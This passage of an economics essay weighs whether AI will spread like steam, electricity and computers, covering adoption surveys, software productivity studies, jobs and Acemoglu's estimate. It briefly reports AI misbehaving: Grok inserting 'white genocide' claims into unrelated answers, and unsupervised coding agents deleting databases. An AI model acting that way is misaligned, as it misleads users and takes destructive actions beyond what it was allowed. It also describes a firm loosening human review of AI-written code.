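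Steam spread slowly for a different reason, however. For much of the delay, the engines were not yet good enough. Watt's low-pressure engines used so much coal that water remained the better choice for many mills. High-pressure engines used about 40% as much coal for the same power, but they needed stronger boilers, so they were worth buying for textile mills only from the 1840s.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, applied the electrical comparison to computers in more detail. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, then by 0.04% a year until 1989. He calculated that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electrification had spread through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century. Many firms had bought personal computers but kept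 their mainframes, and often used the new machines as terminals for the old ones. Staff produced better-looking reports, but firms hardly changed how they organised work. David compared this to group drive, which had also added equipment without changing the factory around it.

American labour productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, but Crafts's figures in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* make the earlier years look less puzzling. Information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added in Britain in any period he measured. Part of the difference, somewhat less than 0.2 points in Crafts's view, comes from American statisticians' generous allowance for improvements in quality. He suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected more from computers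 sooner.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a general explanation for disappointing early productivity statistics. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to invest in training, new procedures and new ways of dividing up work. These investments create lasting value that is mostly left out of national accounts. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level while firms are investing and rises above it when the investments pay off, forming a J-shaped curve.

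A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves some of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new methods let each worker make 1.2 units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
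| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last column values a year of work on the redesign at one unit, the same as a year of making goods. On that basis, productivity never falls, and it rises by 20% in the third year. A statistician who counts only goods would report a 20% fall over two years and then a 50% jump. Even the 20% rise overstates the technology's contribution, because some of the extra output is the return on the 30 worker-years the firm invested in its new methods. A calculation that leaves out this investment counts all the extra output as technical progress.

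At any moment, some firms are investing while others are already benefiting. National figures dip only while hidden investment is growing fast enough to outweigh the returns on earlier investment.

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* extends David's argument to today's AI. That argument is a good reason not to dismiss AI over a few years of weak productivity figures. But it gives no reason to expect a boom, because firms whose redesigns fail report the same figures in the first two years as firms whose redesigns succeed. David also warned that firms adopting new technologies pursue approaches that fail, and that a later recovery is not guaranteed.

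### Would better AI shorten the delay?

In his slides, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories to illustrate why diffusion requires changes to organisations and business models. Manufacturers had usable motors for decades before they saw large gains, because they first had to rebuild their factories and change how people worked. On this argument, a more capable AI model will not remove the delay for firms that adopt it, because they must still make comparable changes to jobs, procedures and legal responsibility themselves.

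The history of electricity supports this only in part, because the technology was improving throughout the delay. According to David, engineers did not have the main components of a universal supply system until about 1902 or 1903. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David and Wright add that electrification sped up substantially only after 1914–17, when power from large regional stations became much cheaper. Reorganisation was slow, but owners also had more reason to reorganise once the technology was better and cheaper. The history of steam supports the inference even less, because weak engines explain much of the delay in its adoption.

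How quickly other countries electrified depended heavily on what they already had in place. In Japan, workshops that could never have afforded a steam engine mechanised with small electric motors. They had little old machinery to scrap, and by 1930 Japanese industry was more electrified than American industry, using technology borrowed entirely from abroad. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright conclude that followers can avoid many of the pioneers' mistakes. If the same holds for AI, the first law firm or hospital to organise its work well around AI may take years to work out how, but its imitators may take far less time.

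An AI agent can also fit into an existing workplace in a way that a motor could not, because it can read the files a firm already has and fill in the forms its staff already use. That should speed up early adoption. But if the larger benefits require a different kind of firm, the gains may still be modest, as they were when factories used one big electric motor to turn their old shafts.

Critics of the comparison also argue that technologies now spread faster. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones sooner. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling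 further behind in how heavily people used them. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still take a long time to change how people work.

David had faced a similar objection, that computers seemed to have spread faster than electric motors. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% of factory power to 38%. Computers appeared to make the same climb in 18 years, measured as a share of the services firms get from all their equipment. He replied that computers should be compared with the smaller motors that drove tools and machines on the factory floor. The share of those motors grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same as the computers' rate of 26.4% between 1979 and 1997. David had to extrapolate the last five years of the computer series, which makes the match less impressive. He also cautioned that such coincidences rarely mean that the underlying causes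 are the same.

Most AI users already have a phone or computer and an internet connection, so they don't have to wait for access as users of electricity had to wait for power stations. That wait was a major cause of delay in Britain. But American manufacturers kept using group drive even where they had electric power, so easy access alone would not have made them redesign their factories.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI, unlike a dynamo, can help with the redesign. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, compare ways of dividing up the work and train the staff. It may also speed up its own improvement, which no engine did. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the slowest changes are agreements among people about who decides, who is liable and what the law allows. AI can draft such an agreement in minutes, but the parties still have to accept it. How much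 the objection should shorten the forecast therefore depends on how much of the old delay was spent working out what to do rather than getting people to do it.

### Horses, growth rates and sudden jumps

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new one. Forecasters could compare AI with cases other than steam, electricity and computers.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Tractors had reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming, and he expected the role of people in production to shrink in the same way. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. That decline took roughly as long as the electrification of factories, so the comparison is about where the process ends and gives no reason to expect AI to spread faster. oliviahelens similarly argues that even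 if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not show AI is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* notes that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and that it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced that too.

The comparison with horses is also incomplete, because horses could not learn a new trade, own the machines that replaced them or vote for laws to protect their jobs. In past industrial revolutions, the mix of jobs changed but employment did not collapse, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises a study by Crafts. That record is reassuring only if AI, like earlier machines, leaves a wide range of work that people do better. Narayanan expects most future work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping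 control of it, a change he compares to the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution. Whether people keep that work depends on AI's eventual abilities and on what societies decide to reserve for humans, and the comparison with horses helps little in predicting either.

The economist Robin Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for another change in the rate of economic growth. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 280 times faster with the move to farming and about 60 times faster with the move to industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

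Two transitions are a very small sample, and figures for the foraging economy are rough. The Industrial Revolution also looks abrupt only on a scale of centuries. Crafts's earlier study reports that British total factor productivity grew by just 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1830, so two generations lived through it without rapid growth. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the important change was a new method of invention, which raised technical progress in the long run. Crafts thinks AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it may make research more productive. If he is right, AI could eventually matter as much as Hanson suggests and still have little visible effect on the statistics for years.

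The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. One was the first nuclear weapons, which far exceeded any earlier explosive. These cases show that progress is not always smooth, but they do not show how common jumps are, because the group went looking for likely ones. Most of the measures were of performance, such as explosive power or the size of ships, and a jump in performance need not bring a jump in everyday use. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test because one government could use the weapon without reorganising an economy. Sudden effects from AI are likewise more plausible where a single user can act alone, as in a cyberattack, than where thousands of firms have to change how they work.

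### Why Narayanan and Kapoor keep the class

Narayanan and Kapoor define "normal" by the relationship between a technology and society, so a technology can transform the world and still be normal. Narayanan gives the internet as an example. Most knowledge work is now done through it, which would have sounded absurd when the internet began, but by his account the change took a few decades, had small effects on productivity and left most professions in place.

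They also compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a customer will make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise, and mistakes in these fields can do serious harm. This evidence supports a forecast of slow change better than any analogy does, because it concerns the technology and institutions in dispute. However, it applies mainly to high-stakes decisions and does not show that firms will be equally slow to change how they write software or answer customers.

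Their definition of "normal" is broad enough to include both electricity and the internet, so a technology could remake most jobs over 30 years without counting against the view. The definition also covers several kinds of resemblance, and AI may resemble earlier technologies in only some of these ways. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) accepts the argument about slow diffusion but objects that "normal" implies a machine that behaves in understandable ways. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent about a day inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Such behaviour gives careful buyers a reason to wait, which supports the normal-technology view's forecast of slow adoption. But it also makes AI harder to control than a dynamo, which counts against the view's claims about safety.

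Garfinkel expects general-purpose technologies to have broad effects that unfold gradually and unevenly, but he thinks AI could become a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaces human labour. A forecaster who accepts this view can use electricity as a guide to the next decade and give it much less weight after that.

### How much three cases can establish

With so few cases, the starting estimate from a reference class depends heavily on how the forecaster reads them. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, about 25 years passed between the first microprocessors and the revival of American productivity in the late 1990s. The average lag is 48 years. But each lag is shorter than the one before, and if the next shrank by the average proportion, it would be about 14 years.

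The forecast also depends on the starting date. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the average lag would put AI's large effects on productivity in about 2070, and the trend toward shorter lags would put them in about 2036. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, the dates are about 2060 and 2026. The same three cases are therefore compatible with effects that are decades away and with effects that should already be appearing.

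David claimed less for the comparison than many who cite it. In 1990 he used the dynamo to argue that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers. He later said the parallel could not show that productivity would surge, or when, because this depended on business and policy decisions that people had yet to make.

When a new case differs from the old ones, a forecaster can keep the old ones as a reference class and adjust only the part of the delay that the difference affects. Suppose, for illustration, that a 40-year delay consists of 10 years working out new methods, then 10 replacing equipment, then 20 waiting for people and institutions to accept the change. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and affected nothing else, the delay would fall to 31 years. To bring it below ten years, AI would have to shorten both of the other parts as well. Existing firms may be slow to change,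 but new firms could build their work around AI from the start, as Japanese workshops did with the small electric motor. How quickly new firms take customers from existing ones could matter more than how quickly existing firms reorganise.

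## How fast AI is being adopted and what it has done to output and jobs

The two camps disagree about how fast AI is spreading now as well as how fast it will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that people are adopting AI at unprecedented speed. In AI as Normal Technology, they remark that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out. Both sides can read the same surveys, and they differ mostly over what counts as adoption and whose adoption matters.

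### Access, use and hours of use

Narayanan and Kapoor note that "thinking" models are little used. They also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than earlier online services. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. It also ends after two months, before most users could have changed how they work. They say ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users.

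Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Both the chart and the slowdown that followed it were weak evidence of how fast AI was being adopted.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks they look at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. He argues that the prediction systems in their list of about 50 applications spread slowly because institutions had to buy them. Before a hospital could use software that predicts sepsis, its medical director had to win over colleagues, pay the developer, hire people to connect the software to the hospital's records and send doctors for training. A doctor can use a chatbot without any of these steps, typing in a treatment plan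 and asking what is missing, whether or not the hospital has a policy on AI.

Alexander cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is too wide for the two surveys to be measuring the same thing. Many more doctors will say they have consulted ChatGPT about a patient at least once than will say they regularly use AI for one particular task.

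Both sides describe much the same behaviour, in which a doctor asks the AI and then decides. Alexander considers this a deeper use of AI than reading a sepsis score. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it sensible, because even an unreliable system can catch mistakes. They also point out that malpractice liability and professional codes still discourage doctors from letting the AI decide.

Time spent with AI gives a better idea of its economic effect than the number of users. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time people spend working with it, then

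gain in labour productivity = share of hours × 25%

which is between 0.125% and 0.875%. At the same rate of saving, a 10% gain would require people to use AI for 40% of all working hours.

Alexander replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because Amazon matters even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. An official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Press reports suggested this had happened in Washington in April 2025, though the government denied it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and start using their own models at once. If this lets them build much better AI, the speed at which hospitals adopt it hardly affects the scenario. This is a coherent reason to disregard average adoption only for people who already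 expect AI to accelerate its own development. Anyone forecasting wages or national output still needs to know how quickly the rest of the economy is adopting AI.

### What the surveys count

Alexander wrote in 2025 that the figures he cited were the lowest they would ever be. Some similar measures soon fell. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports an estimate from that autumn, based on the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had dropped by about a percentage point, to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms employing more than 250 people. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Another, by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, found that daily use at work had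 risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year.

Adoption has risen since, but it is hard to say by how much because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. The old question asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods and services, which a manager might not take to include an accountant's use of a chatbot. The new question is broader, so its results are higher and can't be compared directly with the old ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that, under the new wording, the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. This growth is steady but much slower than the growth in AI's time horizon.

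Surveys with looser definitions give far higher figures. Economists working with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used some form of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports the results of a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's own training programme. The table compares the definitions.

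| Survey | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | Firm used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, weighted by employment | 11% |
| Bick and colleagues, August 2025 | Working-age adult uses generative AI at work every day | 12.6% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small firm has fully integrated AI into its core operations | 15% |
| Hartley and colleagues, September 2025 | Person uses generative AI at work | 37% |
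| NBER, winter 2025–26 | Firm uses any AI technology (United States only) | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small firm uses AI | 86% |

The two Goldman Sachs figures come from the same firms at the same time, so differences in the sample can't explain the gap between them. Quoting only one can make adoption look nearly complete (86%) or barely begun (15%). Firms are also putting AI to more serious use. Among AI-using firms in that survey, the share applying it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. However, the owners surveyed chose to join a business programme, so they may be keener on new methods than most.

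The executives in the NBER survey averaged about an hour and a half of AI use a week, or roughly 4% of a 40-hour week, and 28% did not use it at all. About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity between 2023 and 2025, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. For 2026 to 2028 they expected an average gain of 1.4%. Since 60% expected no effect, the rest must have expected about 3.5% on average, if each firm counts equally. Klement (2026), in *High hopes*, likens the survey to a Rorschach test, because optimists see use spreading quickly and sceptics see three years in which the easiest gains added almost nothing.

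Revenue is the strongest evidence that adoption is fast. Mint put AI revenue across the industry at about $50 billion a year in late 2025. By August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion and Anthropic's above $65 billion, though Reuters attributed the Anthropic figure to a single unnamed source. If both figures are right, two companies were earning at twice the rate of the whole industry less than a year before. Customers who double their spending on a product are probably still using it. But revenue depends on how much computing customers buy, and a programmer who runs several agents all day may bring in as much revenue as hundreds of people who ask a chatbot an occasional question. Revenue can therefore grow fast while the number of firms using AI grows slowly.

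Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much they gain from it. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who could attribute any effect on operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI use might spread without much benefit in law and scientific research because people in these fields compete with one another. Each side may use AI to produce more filings or papers without leaving clients or readers better off.

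### More code, fewer extra products

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Present-day developers with no recorded AI use would have been a worse comparison, because many of them use AI privately.

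The study covers three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, interactive agents edit files alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a result. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of related changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effects were smaller for measures closer to a finished product.

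| Output per developer | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows it. In a version with equal weights,

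output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to review and release the software.

People may not want the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in most of the app stores the study covers, sharply in Apple's, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor, or users need time to discover them. The study omits most software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss improvements there.

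*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. His measure was the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the company's software) per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

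Hardly anything changed when the order went out, but the company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, reaching twice its old level after roughly nine months of use. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. Output improved most in code the company had started since 2022 and barely improved in its older systems, much as electric motors helped most in factories that owners could design from scratch.

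This is one of the largest gains measured in a working company, and the conditions favoured it. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so part of the effect may come from keener developers. The engineers also knew how management was measuring their output. Pull requests, like the commits in the GitHub study, are an intermediate product, so twice as many need not mean twice as much useful software.

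### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor used their three-layer model of software engineering to argue that the pattern will last. In the model, people decide what to build, execute the plan and deliver the product. Even before AI compressed the execution layer, it was smaller than outsiders assume. Studies the pair cite found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. They conclude that making execution instant and perfect would change little.

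They support this with the GitHub study, but they mix results for different sets of tools, comparing an eightfold increase in lines of code with a 30% increase in releases. In the study's May 2026 version, interactive agents alone raised lines of code eightfold and releases by 20%, while all three kinds of tool together raised lines of code seventeenfold and releases by 30%. The correct pairs support their argument at least as well.

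They also cite *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' recorded sessions with agents, which found that only 44% of the code agents write survives into the finished work. An April version of the study gives 59.4%. In that version, programmers who worked with an agent needed a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 lines they kept, while those who left everything to the agent needed 10.7. So for now, close supervision saves time as well as preventing mistakes.

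Suppose deciding, executing and delivering each take a third of the time, as Narayanan estimates, and AI cuts execution time to zero. The table shows how much more a developer can produce in an hour if AI also reduces the time people spend on deciding and delivering.

| Cut in human time on the outer layers | Time per project (before = 100) | Output per hour (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 1.5 |
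| 25% | 50 | 2 |
| 50% | 33 | 3 |
| 90% | 7 | 15 |

Perfect AI coding alone would raise software output per person by at most 50%. Further gains must come from spending less human time on deciding and delivering, and each saving raises output more than the last because less human time remains. If people keep control of that work and spend as long on it as they do now, the normal-technology forecast for software is about right. If later systems take over most of it, output per person could rise tenfold or more.

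In his Persuasion interview with Narayanan, Mounk suggested that existing companies may insist on having a person to blame when something breaks, but new companies built around AI might organise themselves so that AI replaces more of the human judgement. There are early signs that AI is starting to help with this judgement. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on the essay, writes that AI already helps him both decide what to build and check the result. But he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that his value depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the solution.

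At the company whose output doubled, the load on each code reviewer also doubled. Code review is part of the delivery layer. The company responded by automating it, and within months of the order, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to reverse or repair.

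The company had more code than people could read, and the easiest response was to read less of it, without needing proof that AI could be trusted with this work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard stories of unsupervised agents that delete databases as rare exceptions, which attract attention because most engineers know not to use agents that way. But here a well-run firm relaxed its supervision gradually and saw no immediate harm. They could fairly answer that reversals are a narrow measure of quality, that the risks of code nobody understands may take years to appear, and that the company remained liable throughout. But a firm can accept liability for work that only machines have checked, so legal accountability does not by itself keep a person involved in each decision.

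Their argument about deciding has a similar gap. If people move to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones, human judgement will stay valuable, but firms may need fewer people to exercise it.

### Jobs

The essay is more convincing about layoffs that executives have blamed on AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible, but Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and 150 of the cuts were in its augmented-reality division, a pattern that has little to do with which jobs AI can do. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a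 lack of money.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box if automation contributed to the mass layoffs they must report. None of the more than 160 companies that filed reports in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, the coffee company Nespresso was the only one that had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that firms that need fewer people usually hire more slowly instead of dismissing staff, because dismissals are expensive and lose the knowledge that makes AI useful. If so, AI could be reducing employment substantially and layoff notices would show almost no sign of it. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports this pattern among small firms, which were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. In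 the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, but an owner with five employees who decided against hiring a sixth would also report no change.

Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment in coding jobs has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this effect modest and note that the data miss people who left to start their own businesses. But a shortfall of three points a year adds up to about 10% fewer jobs after three and a half years than there would have been without AI, and about a quarter fewer after ten years.

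Slower hiring would affect young workers first, since they are the ones looking for a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had kept their jobs. In their August 2026 update, they put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but state in the title that there has been no widespread displacement.

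The gap may have other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back in the months around ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which rules out any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. But firms short of money often stop hiring beginners first, and this comparison would not remove that effect. Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026.

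In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by 2024. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Danish firms may differ from American ones, and the data end before coding agents became common. Both results could also be true, since the Danish study looks mainly at people who had jobs, while the American study finds its effect among people who might otherwise have been hired.

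The future of software jobs depends partly on how much more software people want. If AI raises output per engineer by 50%, demand must also grow by 50% for employment to stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to grow at least that much, because people have always found new uses for cheaper software and a modern car already runs on about 100 million lines of code. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests that demand may not grow this much, although they think companies have more unmet demand than consumers, whose time is limited. In the NBER survey, executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees who answered the same questions expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

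### National productivity and Acemoglu's estimate

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to preliminary government figures. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

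The difference of 0.7 points a year is large, but almost half of the period came before ChatGPT. Growth also hasn't risen along with the use of AI. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports revised growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so growth was fastest before agents were in wide use. AI could still have contributed, particularly if firms are making hidden investments that hold down measured productivity, but the national figures can't separate its effect from everything else that changed.

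Economists therefore build estimates from individual tasks. The best known is by Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result known as Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks represent multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Over ten years he gets

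4.6% of tasks × 14.4% cost saving ≈ 0.66%

or less than 0.07% a year. Each of the two inputs is itself a product. Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could do or assist with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, and another that automation would be profitable within ten years in 23% of such cases. Together these give 4.6%. For the saving, he averaged experiments on writing and customer support, in which AI reduced labour costs by 27%. Labour is just over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and his adjusted figure is below 0.53%.

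Everything in Acemoglu's estimate except the theorem and labour's share of costs depends on the state of AI. The list of tasks came from ratings of what models of GPT-4's generation could help with, and the experiments used tools from 2023 or earlier. The estimate of how many tasks would be profitable came from a study of computer vision, where each use needed its own costly system. A general model that a firm can rent by the word has quite different costs. The table uses Acemoglu's method and labour share but changes these inputs.

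| Tasks AI can affect | Share of those that pay | Labour saving on them | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 46% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 19.9% | 46% | 54% | 2.6% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 54% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 54% | 14% |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes in each produce a large change in the result. The result in the last row is about 22 times that in the first. It would add more than a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be a historic boom but far short of the explosive growth that some on the trajectory side expect. The theorem is only a rough guide at that scale, since it is exact only for small changes. If tasks complement each other as closely as they seem to in software, the gain from the automated tasks shrinks as the rest become the bottleneck.

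*contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The 0.66% estimate includes only the first two. It also leaves out new products and faster science, where people on the trajectory side expect most of the benefit.

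The speed of adoption also matters, because savings that arrive in the ninth year add little to a ten-year total. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on comparable earlier technologies. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but it assumes that AI will spread at a similar pace to those technologies, which is the point in dispute. A gradual result from such a model is therefore not independent support for the normal-technology view.

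Evidence from software since Acemoglu wrote suggests that his figure for the labour saving from AI is still about right for finished work, even though AI has become far better at coding. The rise in commits implies that each one now takes about 64% less of a developer's time, more than twice the saving he assumed. Measured by releases, the saving is about 23%, slightly less than he assumed. His estimate of the share of tasks on which AI pays for itself probably needs a larger correction, since coding agents that hardly existed in 2024 now write most of the code at some firms.

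## Whether AI is a tool, and what would make it more than one

A programmer who reads and corrects what a coding agent writes is using a tool in the ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to say what the agent is when other software reviews its work and the programmer only decides what to ask for. Someone who calls AI a tool may be making any of three claims:

- Goal-setting: a person decides what the thing should achieve.
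- Supervision: a person directs its steps or checks them.
- Complementing: it adds to human work and does not replace the worker.

All three are true of a hammer, so nobody needs to separate them in everyday speech. The table also applies them to some harder cases.

| | Goal-setting | Supervision | Complementing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes, at every blow | Yes |
| Autopilot | Yes; the crew enters the route | Partly; the crew watches and can take over | Mostly; pilots remain, but automation replaced navigators and flight engineers |
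| Trading algorithm | Yes; the firm chooses what to maximise | Mainly through limits that the firm sets in advance | Often not; it does what human traders used to do |
| Employee | Yes, at work | Partly; a manager checks some of the results | Varies; a new hire may help colleagues or replace one |
| Coding agent | Yes for the whole task, but the agent chooses the intermediate goals | Varies from every line to the final result, or less | Disputed |

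Trading shows most clearly that people can set a goal and still lose control of the steps. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour because faulty software placed orders that nobody at the firm wanted. The software had no aims of its own, so people can lose control of a machine even if it is not an agent in any deep sense.

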